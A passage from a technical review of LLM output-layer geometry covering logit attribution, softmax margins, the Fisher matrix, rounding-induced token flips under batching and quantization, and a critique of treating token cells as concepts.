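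We cannot avoid this choice by looking at A's logit alone. The second component contributes −2 to that logit, but adding (−5, 0) to every row of W would change the contribution to +0.5 without changing any probability. A contribution to a single logit therefore depends on an arbitrary offset shared by all rows of W, which cancels in the difference between two logits.

Several studies compare two tokens by the difference in their scores. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) compares a correct token with an incorrect one and finds that layer 9 contributes most to the correct token's lead, while layers 10 and 11 reduce it. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) examines Pythia-6.9b on prompts where a factual token competes with a counterfactual one, and finds that some attention heads favour the factual token and others the counterfactual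 one.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) instead measures what the late layers contribute to a single logit, that of a word the model has been instructed not to use. When the model obeyed, feed-forward blocks contributed +9.7 and attention −1.2. When it failed, they contributed +12.4 and −0.8. The late layers therefore raised the forbidden word's logit more in the failures, but the word's probability also depends on how much they raised the other logits.

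The terms of the formula add up exactly, but they do not necessarily predict the effect of removing a component, because removal changes rms(x). *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that methods of this kind treat such normalization factors as constants. In a model with RMSNorm and no biases, the change in rms(x) affects only the size of the logit differences, not their signs.

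Removing a component also changes the input of every later layer, which can matter much more than the component's direct contribution. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that the later half of a model's layers had about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half. But removing the 16 components with the largest contributions from the later half changed 32% of predictions, and doing the same in the earlier half changed 29%. Direct attribution misses most of the effect that early layers have through later ones.

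An intervention can check an attribution. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a transformer that places digits in a Sudoku-like grid. Direct logit attribution showed that some heads lower the logits of digits already present in a particular group of rows or columns. Replacing the output of a head that specializes in columns 4 to 6 with its average produced a gap of 1.43 logits in the target comparison and −0.17 in the control, which supports the attribution.

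### What softmax adds to the cells

Temperature controls how closely the softmax probabilities follow the cells. Scott makes this precise with a smooth version of the maximum, which satisfies

max_i ℓ_i ≤ T log Σ_i exp(ℓ_i / T) ≤ max_i ℓ_i + T log V

At h = (1, −0.2), where the highest logit is 4, the middle expression is about 4.059 for T = 1 and 4.001 for T = 0.5. Its graph over the hidden space is a rounded surface above the flat pieces of the upper envelope. As T falls to zero, the surface descends to those pieces.

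The boundaries sharpen at the same rate. The zone where A's share of the combined probability of A and C goes from 10% to 90% is 0.69 wide at T = 1 and 0.069 wide at T = 0.1. In the limit as T approaches 0, the top token has a probability of 1 inside its cell, and the probability jumps at the facet, where the two tied tokens have one half each.

At T = 1, the margin m limits the probability of the top token without determining it. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(ℓ_t), where t is the top token, gives

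p_t = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠t} exp(−(ℓ_t − ℓ_j)))

Each of the V − 1 gaps in the sum is at least m, and the runner-up's gap is exactly m. The sum is therefore largest when all the other tokens tie with the runner-up, and smallest when their logits are so low that only the runner-up counts:

1 / (1 + (V − 1)e^−m) ≤ p_t ≤ 1 / (1 + e^−m)

For the toy model's margin of 3.1, the limits are 0.88 and 0.96, and A's actual probability is 0.94. The limits are much further apart in a large vocabulary. With the 248,320 tokens of the Qwen model studied in *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds* (Brett, 2026), a margin of 1 means the top token's probability can be anywhere from about 0.001% to 73%. Only a margin above ln(V − 1), about 12.4, guarantees that the top token has more than half the probability.

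Real models are unlikely to come near the lower limit, because the softmax bottleneck makes it hard for all the other tokens to tie. But the margin by itself is still a poor measure of confidence. In LLMbench's two examples, the margins are both small, about 0.08 and 0.28, while the top tokens have probabilities of 15% and 49%.

Points on a boundary have a margin of zero, but their probability distributions can be less uncertain than those of points inside a cell. At (2, 4), on the facet between A and B, these two tokens share 99% of the probability and the entropy is 1.07 bits. At (0.1, 0.1), inside A's cell, all four tokens have sizeable probabilities and the entropy is 1.95 bits. Mabrok describes boundary points as maximally ambiguous, which is true if ambiguity means a margin of zero but not if it means high entropy.

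A measure that combines margin and confidence is the gap between the two highest probabilities, which equals p_t(1 − e^−m). *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (2026) uses it to test whether a model keeps its top token when its attention can draw on only a few selected earlier tokens. The test also needs the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

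KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

Pinsker's inequality implies that the top token cannot have changed if the divergence is less than half the squared gap. At h = (1, −0.2) the gap is 0.90, so any change with a divergence below about 0.40 leaves A on top.

### The Fisher matrix

A small move of h changes the probabilities more in some directions than in others. To find out how much, start with the gradient of a token's log probability:

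∇ log p_i = w_i − w̄, where w̄ = Σ_j p_j w_j

The first term comes from the logit and the second from the softmax denominator. The vector w̄ is the average of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the current probabilities. It lies inside the convex hull of those vectors and approaches w_i when token i has nearly all the probability.

The Fisher matrix averages the products of these gradients over the tokens:

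G(h) = Σ_i p_i (w_i − w̄)(w_i − w̄)ᵀ

Multiplying out the brackets gives Σ_i p_i w_i w_iᵀ − w̄ w̄ᵀ. Since w̄ = Wᵀp, this is the same as

G(h) = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. G is thus the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors under the model's current probabilities. For a small move δ, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is about ½ δᵀGδ.

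Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested this approximation by making small changes at intermediate layers in 11 models from six families. The formula therefore also had to account for the layers above, as it does in *FishBack* (2026). Across 99 measurements, the median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, with a range from 0.948 to 1.224.

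The matrix also has a direct connection to the bisectors:

δᵀGδ = Σ_{i<j} p_i p_j ((w_i − w_j) · δ)²

Each pair of tokens contributes the squared change in its log-odds, weighted by the product of the two probabilities. If only two tokens have non-negligible probability, G measures only movement perpendicular to their bisector. If one token has nearly all the probability, every product is small, so moving in any direction has little effect. A pair of near-synonyms also contributes little, even when both are likely, because their log-odds hardly change.

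At h = (1, −0.2), the facet between A and C is by far the nearest, but that pair accounts for only a quarter of the effect of a small step straight towards the facet. More than half comes from A and D, because D is about twelve times as probable as C. For a step of 0.1, the formula gives a divergence of 0.0027, and the exact value is 0.0030.

We can also ask how much each token adds to the total sensitivity, the sum of the diagonal entries of G. Token i adds its probability times ‖w_i − w̄‖². In the toy model this gives:

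| Token | Probability | Squared distance from w̄ | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.942 | 0.04 | 5% |
| D | 0.042 | 8.1 | 47% |
| B | 0.012 | 18.3 | 29% |
| C | 0.003 | 37.9 | 18% |

A has the most probability but the smallest share of the total sensitivity, because w̄ is almost at w_A. The less likely tokens therefore matter more than you would expect from their probabilities. Brett computes the Fisher matrix from only the top five tokens, which saves time, and acknowledges that this neglects the rest. Keeping only the top two tokens in the toy model would lose nearly half of the total sensitivity, along with all sensitivity to moves parallel to the A–D bisector.

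Picozzi uses the same weights, in standardized coordinates, to predict how unevenly real models respond. He sorts the tokens' weights from largest to smallest and uses them to estimate the eigenvalues of G, which measure sensitivity along G's main perpendicular directions. In nine models, the estimates for the 8th to 32nd eigenvalues were typically off by a factor of 1.15 to 1.23. The measured eigenvalues fall roughly in inverse proportion to their rank, so a few directions matter much more than the others.

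A straight path to another token's cell can also raise the probability of a third token. On the way from h to the nearest point of C's cell, D's probability rises from 4% to 18%. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) observed a similar effect in Gemma-3-4B. As they moved a hidden state in a straight line to turn verbs such as "maintain" into "maintains", much of the probability went to the unrelated token "to". They prove that the path with the smallest KL divergence instead moves w̄ in a straight line, so h usually follows a curve.

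The KL divergence can also define the nearest cell in a way that does not depend on the coordinates. Each neighbouring cell is measured by the smallest divergence from h to any point on the facet it shares with h's cell. In the toy model, this is about 0.62 for B's cell and 0.64 for C's, so B is slightly nearer. The minimum for B is at about (1.02, 2.04), where A and B each have a probability of 47%. This point is far from the one on the facet that is nearest to h in straight-line distance.

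## How close real hidden states lie to a boundary

The margin measures how close a hidden state is to a boundary, and it does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Many hidden states from ordinary text lie close to a boundary by this measure.

### Margins in ordinary text

Mabrok's *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports margins for six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. He ran each model on random passages from the validation part of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recorded about 1,800 final hidden states per model. Brett then measured margins at 256,577 positions of the same text in Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a newer model with about 4.2 billion parameters.

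| Model | Parameters | 5th percentile | Median margin | 95th percentile | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 0.041 | 0.487 | 1.484 | 51% |
| OPT-125M | 125M | 0.050 | 0.536 | 1.701 | 47% |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 0.048 | 0.507 | 1.651 | 49% |
| Pythia-1B | 1B | 0.047 | 0.555 | 1.706 | 45% |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.3B | 0.055 | 0.641 | 1.703 | 40% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 0.047 | 0.586 | 1.756 | 43% |
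| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 4.2B | 0.065 | 1.030 | 6.153 | 30% |

At a margin of 0.5, the top token is 1.65 times as probable as the runner-up. About half of the positions in the small models have a smaller margin, as do three in ten in the Qwen model.

Predictions with small margins are wrong more often. In Brett's data, the top token matched the actual next token at 22% of positions with a margin below 0.5, 47% of those with a margin between 1 and 2, and 99% of those with a margin above 5.

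Brett attributes the larger margins of the Qwen model to its size, but another measurement makes this doubtful. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) recorded margins for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, on similar text from WikiText-2. About 32% of the margins were below 0.5, the median was just under 1, and a quarter were 2 or more. This small model's margins are much closer to Brett's than to those of Mabrok's larger models.

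The upper ends of Mabrok's distributions are also surprisingly low. A margin of 1.76 limits the top token's probability to 85%, so GPT-2 XL would exceed that probability at fewer than one position in twenty. The correlation between margin and entropy is −0.16 to −0.23 in his models but −0.65 in Brett's. Training data, tokenizers, passage lengths and how hidden states were extracted could all contribute to these differences. The table is weak evidence about the effect of model size until someone measures all the models with the same procedure.

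### Why the share grows in proportion to ε

Mabrok calls the set of hidden states with a margin below ε the expressibility gap, and writes η(ε) for the share of all hidden states that falls in it. His Theorem 10.5 predicts that η(ε) grows in proportion to ε when ε is small.

He assumes that the hidden states fill a smooth, bounded k-dimensional surface inside the d-dimensional space. On this surface, the boundaries between cells are walls with k − 1 dimensions. As h moves directly away from a wall, the margin grows at a rate ‖∇m‖, the length of its gradient, so the states with a margin below ε form a thin layer about ε/‖∇m‖ thick on each side of the wall.

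To add up the volume of this layer, Mabrok cuts it into sheets on which the margin has a constant value c. The distance between the sheets for c and c + dc is dc/‖∇m‖. Multiplying this thickness by the area of the sheet and adding up all the sheets gives the coarea formula:

volume = ∫₀^ε ( ∫_{m=c} dA / ‖∇m‖ ) dc

For small ε, each sheet is nearly a parallel copy of the wall, so the inner integral hardly changes with c. The volume is therefore a constant times ε, plus a correction of order ε². Mabrok gives the constant as A/λ, where A is the total area of the walls and λ is a lower bound on the gradient near them.

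We can check the constant in the toy model. Suppose the hidden states are spread evenly over the circle of radius √2. The circle has only one dimension and the theorem requires at least two, but the calculation is the same. The walls are the three points where the circle crosses a facet. Along the circle, the margin rises at a rate of 4.47 from the A–B and B–C facets and 6.32 from the C–A facet. On each side of a wall, the margin stays below ε for a distance of about ε divided by the rate, so the total length is about 1.21ε. The circumference is 8.89, so η(ε) ≈ 0.136ε, and about 7% of the circle has a margin below 0.5.

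Mabrok's formula, with A = 3 and λ = 4.47, gives only 0.075ε. Two errors in the proof pull in opposite directions. It uses the lower bound λ as if it were the gradient's value everywhere, which makes the layer too thick beside the steeper wall. It also counts one sheet for each value of the margin, although there is one on each side of the wall, and this halves the result. The corrected formula is

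volume ≈ 2ε ∫_{walls} dA / ‖∇m‖

The volume is still proportional to ε, so the errors affect the constant and leave the predicted growth intact.

### What the straight line can show

To test the prediction, Mabrok plotted log η(ε) against log ε. If η(ε) = αε^β, the points lie on a straight line with slope β, and the theorem predicts a slope of 1. His six slopes ranged from 0.87 to 1.12, and R², which measures how closely the points follow the line, was above 0.985 in every model. Brett found a slope of 0.912 with an R² of 0.9997. Both regard the fit as confirming the theorem.

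The fit is much weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any distribution would produce it. Let f be the probability density of the margins, whatever produces them. If f is smooth near zero, then

η(ε) = f(0) ε + ½ f′(0) ε² + …

If f(0) is positive, the first term dominates for small ε and the growth is nearly linear. The same growth can occur without a latent semantic manifold. For example, if buses arrive at random, one per minute on average, the share of waits shorter than ε minutes is 1 − e^(−ε). Fitting a line to this formula on log-log axes at ε = 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 gives a slope of 0.95 and an R² of 0.999.

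A high R² is also easy to get for a quantity that can only rise. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) notes, about a different log-log fit, that any smooth rising relation almost automatically gives an R² near one when a dozen points are spread over two or three powers of ten.

The slope is more informative than R². The measured slopes are near 1, which fits a finite, positive density of margins at zero. The slope would be 2 or more if f(0) were zero, and it would stay clearly below 1, however small ε became, if the density grew without limit near the boundaries.

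A slope slightly below 1 means that the density falls as the margin grows. Brett attributes the slope of 0.912 to a positive ε² term, but the term must be negative, because a positive one would push the slope above 1. He also writes that all six of Mabrok's slopes are below 1, but three are above it (1.117 for GPT-2, 1.030 for Pythia-160M and 1.021 for Pythia-1B). Those three may be due to chance. Only about twenty of GPT-2's 1,800 hidden states would have a margin below 0.01, so the lower end of the line is fitted to very few observations. Felicio checked the density in 42 combinations of model and text, and in all of them it fell as the margin increased from zero.

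Another difficulty is that the theorem concerns volume, while the data are a sample of text. Mabrok measures volume with the Fisher matrix, which shrinks regions where one token has nearly all the probability. If we ignore all other tokens, a straight line that crosses the wall between two tokens has a Fisher length of π. The part with a margin below 0.5 has a length of about 0.49, or 16% of the total. That share would be the same for a model whose margins on real text were nearly always above 10.

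In a text sample, each part of a wall counts in proportion to how often hidden states occur near it. A smaller coefficient α can therefore mean a smaller wall area, a steeper margin beside the wall, or text whose hidden states fall near the wall less often. Mabrok attributes the larger margins of his bigger models to a steeper gradient, but either of the other two causes could produce larger margins. He also uses the fitted slopes in place of α, but the slope is the exponent β, and α comes from the height of the line. Dividing 0.05 by the 5th percentile of the margins gives a rough estimate of α, which is 1.2 for GPT-2, 0.9 for OPT-1.3B and 0.77 for Brett's model. Brett's own fit gives 0.762.

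The 5th percentiles of Mabrok's six models all lie between 0.041 and 0.055. He sees this similarity as a sign of an "irreducible ambiguity floor" in language, but one position in twenty lies below the 5th percentile, so it is not a floor. Each estimate also has a sampling error of about 0.01 in either direction, which is enough to hide moderate differences between the models.

A small margin does not imply that the vocabulary is too coarse for what the model represents, although the name "expressibility gap" suggests this. If a text reports the toss of a fair coin and the next token is either "heads" or "tails", a model that predicts this perfectly assigns both tokens equal probability. Its margin is then zero, even though the vocabulary contains both of the words it needs.

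### Only 223 different margins

Most models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart. Logits of 20.06 and 20.01 therefore both round to 20, which turns a margin of 0.05 into an exact tie. Rounding can also widen a margin: logits of 20.07 and 20.05 round to 20.125 and 20, so the margin grows from 0.02 to 0.125.

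When Brett first computed the margins in bfloat16, they took only 223 different values across 256,577 positions. The measured η(ε) therefore rose in steps, and for very small ε it stayed at the share of exact ties instead of falling towards zero. R² was 0.927.

Brett then converted the final hidden states and the output matrix to float32, which has 24 significant binary digits, and repeated only the last multiplication. This produced 238,399 different margins and raised R² to 0.9997. The slope fell from 0.957 to 0.912, and α rose from 0.655 to 0.762.

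The hidden states still came from a bfloat16 computation, so the recomputed margins are precise values for slightly inaccurate hidden states. Having many different values doesn't mean each one is accurate to several decimal places. A model that runs in bfloat16 also chooses its tokens from the rounded logits, so Brett describes the finest differences as a property of the learned geometry that doesn't affect the running model. Felicio found exact ties for first place at 0.15% to 6.21% of greedy steps in bfloat16, with a median of 1.16%.

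### When rounding picks the token

Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. With three significant decimal digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

The order of addition can change between requests even when the text is the same. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and its GPU programs split long sums differently depending on the batch size. The same batch always gives the same result, but the number of other requests varies, and users can't control it.

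Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different texts, which were all identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed after saying that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in, where 992 texts continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the model ran on programs that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, these programs took 42 seconds instead of 26.

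*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) gives the exact condition for a change of this kind, often called a token flip. If rounding adds an error e_i to each logit, token j overtakes the top token t when

e_j − e_t > ℓ_t − ℓ_j

If no logit is off by more than δ, the top token stays the same whenever the margin between the top two logits exceeds 2δ. Errors of this size can therefore change the top token only for states close to a boundary, where the margin is at most 2δ.

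Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B in float16, which has three more bits of precision than bfloat16. They ran each sequence alone and in a batch of 32, and compared the top token at each of 32,640 steps.

| Margin | Steps | Share of steps | Density (share per unit of margin) | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 1,405 | 4.3% | 0.86 | 62 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1,158 | 3.5% | 0.71 | 0 |
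| 0.1 to 0.25 | 3,139 | 9.6% | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 4,682 | 14.3% | 0.57 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 6,720 | 20.6% | 0.41 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 7,370 | 22.6% | 0.23 | 0 |
| 2 or more | 8,166 | 25.0% | – | 0 |

Flips occurred at 62 steps (0.19%), all with a margin below 0.05. Running the sequences alone a second time produced no flips, so batching caused them. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also cite rates of 0.3% to 1.3% from earlier work on larger models.

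In a separate comparison of number formats, the rounding steps in bfloat16 were eight times as large as in float16, and bfloat16 produced about seven times as many flips (320 against 45). Float32 produced none. These counts fit the near-linear growth, because if the share of margins below ε is proportional to ε, a larger error should put proportionally more tokens at risk. The size of the error therefore matters as much as the distribution of margins, although *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* argues that the chance of a flip depends mainly on the distribution.

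These rates apply only to particular set-ups. In a related model, batching changed over half of the margins for sequences of 256 tokens and none for sequences of 512, because the software happened to add in the same order at the longer length. On Apple's graphics hardware, the outputs were identical at the shapes tested.

A low rate per token still adds up over a long text. If each token flipped independently with a probability of 1%, half the texts would contain a flip within about 70 tokens. After the first flip, the two runs continue from different texts, so they can choose different tokens even where the margin is large.

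Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on whole answers by running four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, over 90% of the answers to a set of maths problems diverged at some point in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in float32. On a 30-problem competition, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, or nearly three problems.

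One example shows the effect of bfloat16 rounding. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%, a logit margin of 0.125, which is exactly one bfloat16 step for logits between 16 and 32. In another run, both had about 46.6%, and the model chose "have".

A flip need not make the whole answer less probable, because greedy decoding picks one token at a time and never compares the probabilities of whole sequences. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a similar margin for whole outputs as the squared difference between the log probabilities of the two most likely sequences.

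### Larger errors from compression

Quantization stores a model's weights or intermediate results with fewer bits, which saves memory but usually causes larger errors than a change of batch size. Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with the originals. Each copy and its original scored the same text at every position, so one flip could not cause others by changing the text.

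For small errors, the flip rate follows from the density of margins at zero. An error that lowers the margin by x causes a flip if the margin was less than x, which is true for a share of about f(0)x. About half of the errors lower the margin and half raise it, so

flip rate ≈ f(0) × (average change in margin) / 2

With Brett's density of about 0.76 and an average change of 0.05, the formula predicts flips at 1.9% of positions. It covers only flips between the top two tokens, but a third token overtakes the leader more often as errors grow.

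The formula also explains why KL divergence, the usual measure of compression damage, is hard to convert into a flip rate. Doubling a small error in the logits doubles the change in margin but quadruples the KL divergence, so the flip rate grows roughly with the square root of the divergence. The ratio of the flip rate to that square root varied about fourfold across models and texts. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, tracked the flip rate more closely. The flip rate was typically 1.05 times the total variation, and within 0.89 to 1.29 times in 95% of cases.

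With 4-bit weights, simple rounding gave a median KL divergence of 0.108. Felicio's conversion factors imply that this would change roughly 4% to 19% of the top tokens, depending on the model and the text. With 2-bit weights, 94% to 100% of the top tokens changed.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports higher disagreement for milder compression, with about 40% of tokens differing under an 8-bit attention cache and 42.8% under 4-bit weights. It proposes that the flip rate levels off near 40% once errors from any source reach the typical margin of 1 to 3 logits, but Felicio's results for 2-bit weights contradict a general ceiling at that level. When each version of a model continues its own text, one early flip can also make most later tokens disagree, so the measured disagreement can be far higher than the share of hidden states that compression pushes across a boundary.

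## Do cells and their weights carry meaning?

Ma and Wolfinger propose treating a token's cell as a concept. In their framework, the concept "dog" is the cell of the token "dog", and the category "pet" is the union of the cells of "dog", "cat", "bird" and other pets. They also argue that the power weights show which concepts are more general. Treating cells as concepts is a definition, which may or may not be useful, but the argument about weights makes a claim about trained models, and its proof contains an error.

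### Concepts as regions

Many researchers treat a concept as a direction in hidden space, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. Early versions define a direction by the difference between two contrasting words, but one pair of words can fit several concepts. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the step from "king" to "queen" could mean male to female, words starting with k to words starting with q, or one playing card to the next lower one.

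A cell can be defined without a contrasting word. The output layer determines its walls exactly, whereas a direction has no definite point at which the concept begins or ends. Changes of coordinates that leave a model's probabilities unchanged preserve the cells but can change the angle between two directions. A cell can also belong to several categories at once, as "cat" belongs to both "pet" and "mammal".

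Defining a concept by a token's cell turns the concept into a prediction about the next token. While a model reads a text about dogs, its hidden state is usually in the cell of whatever comes next, such as "is" or "the", and rarely in the cell of "dog". Concepts without a token of their own, such as sycophancy, have no cell. Golechha and colleagues make the same objection to directions defined by pairs of single tokens. Another difficulty, which Ma and Wolfinger acknowledge, is that the token "dog" can also be part of a word like "dogma".

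A union of cells also doesn't reflect how the model divides its probability among tokens. Suppose "the" has 30%, "cat" and "dog" have 25% each, and "bird" has 20%. The three pets have 70% in total, but the hidden state is in the cell of "the", outside the union of cells that represents "pet".

### Separating two cells and two categories

Ma and Wolfinger use cells to make "linear" precise. Two concepts are linearly separable if they lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary. Any two cells are linearly separable because their bisector is a flat boundary between them.

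A hyperplane may not be able to separate a category's cells from the rest, because a union of convex sets need not be convex. In the toy model without biases, A has the highest logit at (1, 1.9) and C has the highest at (−1, 0.4). At their midpoint, (0, 1.15), B has the highest logit, 2.3. Any half-plane that contains the first two points also contains their midpoint, so no line can separate the cells of A and C from the cell of B.

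In thousands of dimensions, this is what we should expect of nearly every category. Take random unembedding vectors, which are almost perpendicular to each other and have squared lengths near d. Let tokens i and j belong to a category and let k be any token outside it, and consider the hidden states

x = 2w_i − w_j + w_k
y = 2w_j − w_i + w_k

At x, token i has a logit of about 2d and token k has about d, so i wins. By symmetry, j wins at y. At the midpoint of x and y, ½w_i + ½w_j + w_k, token k has a logit of about d and the other two have about half that, so k wins. No flat boundary can therefore separate the category's cells from k's. But real hidden states fill only a small part of each cell, so a flat boundary may still separate the states that occur in practice.

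Theorem 4.3 of Ma and Wolfinger gives a linear-programming test for two categories, which requires a gap of positive width between them. In a model without biases, all the cells meet at the origin, so no such gap exists and the test fails for every pair of categories, even when each is a single cell. Allowing a gap of zero would fix this.

### Can a classifier tell animals from plants?

The experiment on separability represents each token by a single point instead of its whole cell. Ma and Wolfinger took their words from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and kept only those that are a single token and whose main sense fits the category. For Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, this left 93 words for animals, 48 for plants, 498 for cognition and 1,302 for events.

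They then trained linear classifiers, which divide two groups with one flat boundary. For animals and plants, each run used 40 words of each kind, with 60% for training and the rest for testing. They repeated each comparison 500 times with three representations of a word: its whitened unembedding vector, a final hidden vector, and one based on the word's cell. Whitening shifts and rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. The table gives the average share of test words the classifiers got wrong.

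| Model | Task | Whitened vector | Final hidden vector | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Animal or plant | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.111 |
| Phi-2 | Event or cognition | 0.213 | 0.192 | 0.180 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Animal or plant | 0.087 | 0.148 | 0.108 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Event or cognition | 0.218 | 0.226 | 0.206 |
| Pythia-70M | Animal or plant | 0.167 | 0.196 | 0.179 |
| Pythia-70M | Event or cognition | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.193 |
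| Gemma-3-270M | Animal or plant | 0.101 | 0.120 | 0.128 |
| Gemma-3-270M | Event or cognition | 0.237 | 0.242 | 0.198 |

When Ma and Wolfinger mixed the two categories at random, the error rose to about 0.5 for every method, so the classifiers had learned something real about the words. The cell representation had the lowest error in all four comparisons of events and cognition, but whitened vectors did better on animals and plants in three of the four models.

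It is unclear what the classifier received in the cell condition. The paper describes the input as the "lifted point" ‖c_i‖² − r_i². With Ma and Wolfinger's sites c_i = w_i/2 and weights r_i² = b_i + ‖w_i‖²/4, this comes to

‖w_i‖²/4 − b_i − ‖w_i‖²/4 = −b_i

The Gemma and Pythia models have no output biases, so this number would be zero for every word. A classifier given the same input for every word can do no better than chance, but the errors were far below 0.5, so the experiment must have used a different input. The appendix adds only that the representations follow Theorem 4.1, which gives the centres and weights.

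The classifier's input may have been the centre together with the lifted value. In a model without biases, this amounts to half the unembedding vector and doesn't depend on the weights. Or the input may have been the centre together with the weight, which would add one number, a quarter of the unembedding vector's squared length. Ma and Wolfinger conclude that the weights improve separability, but to show this they would need to run the same classifier on the centres alone.

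The choice of coordinates could also explain the differences. With 48 training words and at least 512 dimensions, a flat boundary can perfectly separate almost any two groups of words, whatever they mean. Whitening leaves the same groups separable, but it can change which boundary the training method picks and therefore how well that boundary works on new words. On Phi-2, the gap between 0.111 and 0.121 is only about a third of a word in a test set of 32. The runs all draw on the same 141 animals and plants, so averaging over 500 runs makes the gap fairly reliable for those words but not necessarily for others.

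### The domination score

To find out which of two concepts is more general, Ma and Wolfinger define a domination score. For tokens j and k it is

S(j → k) = r_j² − r_k² − ‖c_j − c_k‖²

Inserting their centres and weights and expanding the squares gives

S(j → k)
= b_j − b_k + ¼‖w_j‖² − ¼‖w_k‖² − ¼‖w_j − w_k‖²
= ½(w_j · w_k − ‖w_k‖²) + b_j − b_k

This is the logit of j minus the logit of k at the hidden state h = w_k/2, which is k's centre. A positive score means that k's centre lies on j's side of their bisector and, if k has a real ball, that more than half of that ball lies inside j's.

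In the toy model without biases, A's logit at (0.5, 0.25) is 2 and D's is 0.625, so S(A → D) = ½(4 − 1.25) = 1.375. The score of B over D is −0.125.

Theorem 4.4 is the much stronger claim that if S(j → k) is positive, k's cell lies inside j's cell, as the concept "dog" lies inside the concept "animal". But the cells of a power diagram do not overlap, so k's cell can lie inside j's only if k's cell is empty.

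A one-dimensional example shows the failure. Let w_1 = 4 and w_2 = 1, with no biases. Token 1 has the larger logit when h is positive, and token 2 has the larger logit when h is negative, so their cells are opposite half-lines. But S(1 → 2) = ½(4 − 1) = 1.5, so the theorem would imply that the second cell lies inside the first.

The proof wrongly extends a result from one point to all points. At k's centre, the power with respect to j is smaller than the power with respect to k. The power with respect to k is lowest there, but this doesn't make j's power smaller everywhere, because the power with respect to j also changes as h moves. If h moves in the direction of w_k − w_j, k's logit rises relative to j's without limit and eventually exceeds it.

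The theorem still fails when biases are added. With b_D = 1, D's cell becomes a triangle around the origin that shares only an edge with A's cell, but the score of A over D is still positive, at 0.375.

The score also depends on where we place the centres. In the one-dimensional example, subtracting 2 from both unembedding vectors changes them to 2 and −1. Every probability stays the same, but the score of token 1 over token 2 changes from 1.5 to −1.5. The sign of the score is therefore not a property of the model's predictions, even for a single pair of tokens.

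### Detecting hierarchy

The score could still work in practice despite the faulty theorem behind it. Ma and Wolfinger first tried it on the token "Dogs" in Phi-2. They used it to identify "puppy", "furry" and "barking" as more specific terms and "Pets", "mammalian" and "Animals" as more general ones. The distance between the vectors did not separate the two groups. The first group fits only loosely, since "furry" and "barking" are not kinds of dog.

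They also ran a larger test on the four WordNet categories. For each word in a category, they computed the score of the parent, such as "animal", and subtracted the parent's average score over a random set of background tokens. If the result was positive, the word counted as correctly placed under the parent. The table gives the share of words that passed, with the random baseline in brackets.

| Category | Phi-2 | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-270M |
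|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.73 (0.51) | 0.92 (0.54) | 0.57 (0.58) | 0.96 (0.48) |
| Plant | 0.88 (0.52) | 0.90 (0.54) | 0.61 (0.58) | 0.95 (0.46) |
| Event | 0.72 (0.52) | 0.56 (0.54) | 0.75 (0.57) | 0.98 (0.47) |
| Cognition | 0.59 (0.51) | 0.45 (0.54) | 0.65 (0.58) | 0.95 (0.46) |

Most of these results are well above the baseline, but two are below it. A rival method, Xiong's Lattice Geometry, mostly stayed near 0.5. That comparison is weak evidence because the method needs a list of attributes such as "can fly", which Xiong has not published. Ma and Wolfinger used the vectors' principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most, instead, and suggest that this may explain the method's poor results.

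The accuracy counts only words that belong to the category, so a rule that placed every word under "animal" would be 100% accurate. To find out whether the score separates animals from other words, we would also need to know how often it places words like "sofa" or "election" under "animal".

### Length as a rival explanation

Without biases, the score after subtracting the background average is

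½ w_j · (w_k − a) − ½(‖w_k‖² − q)

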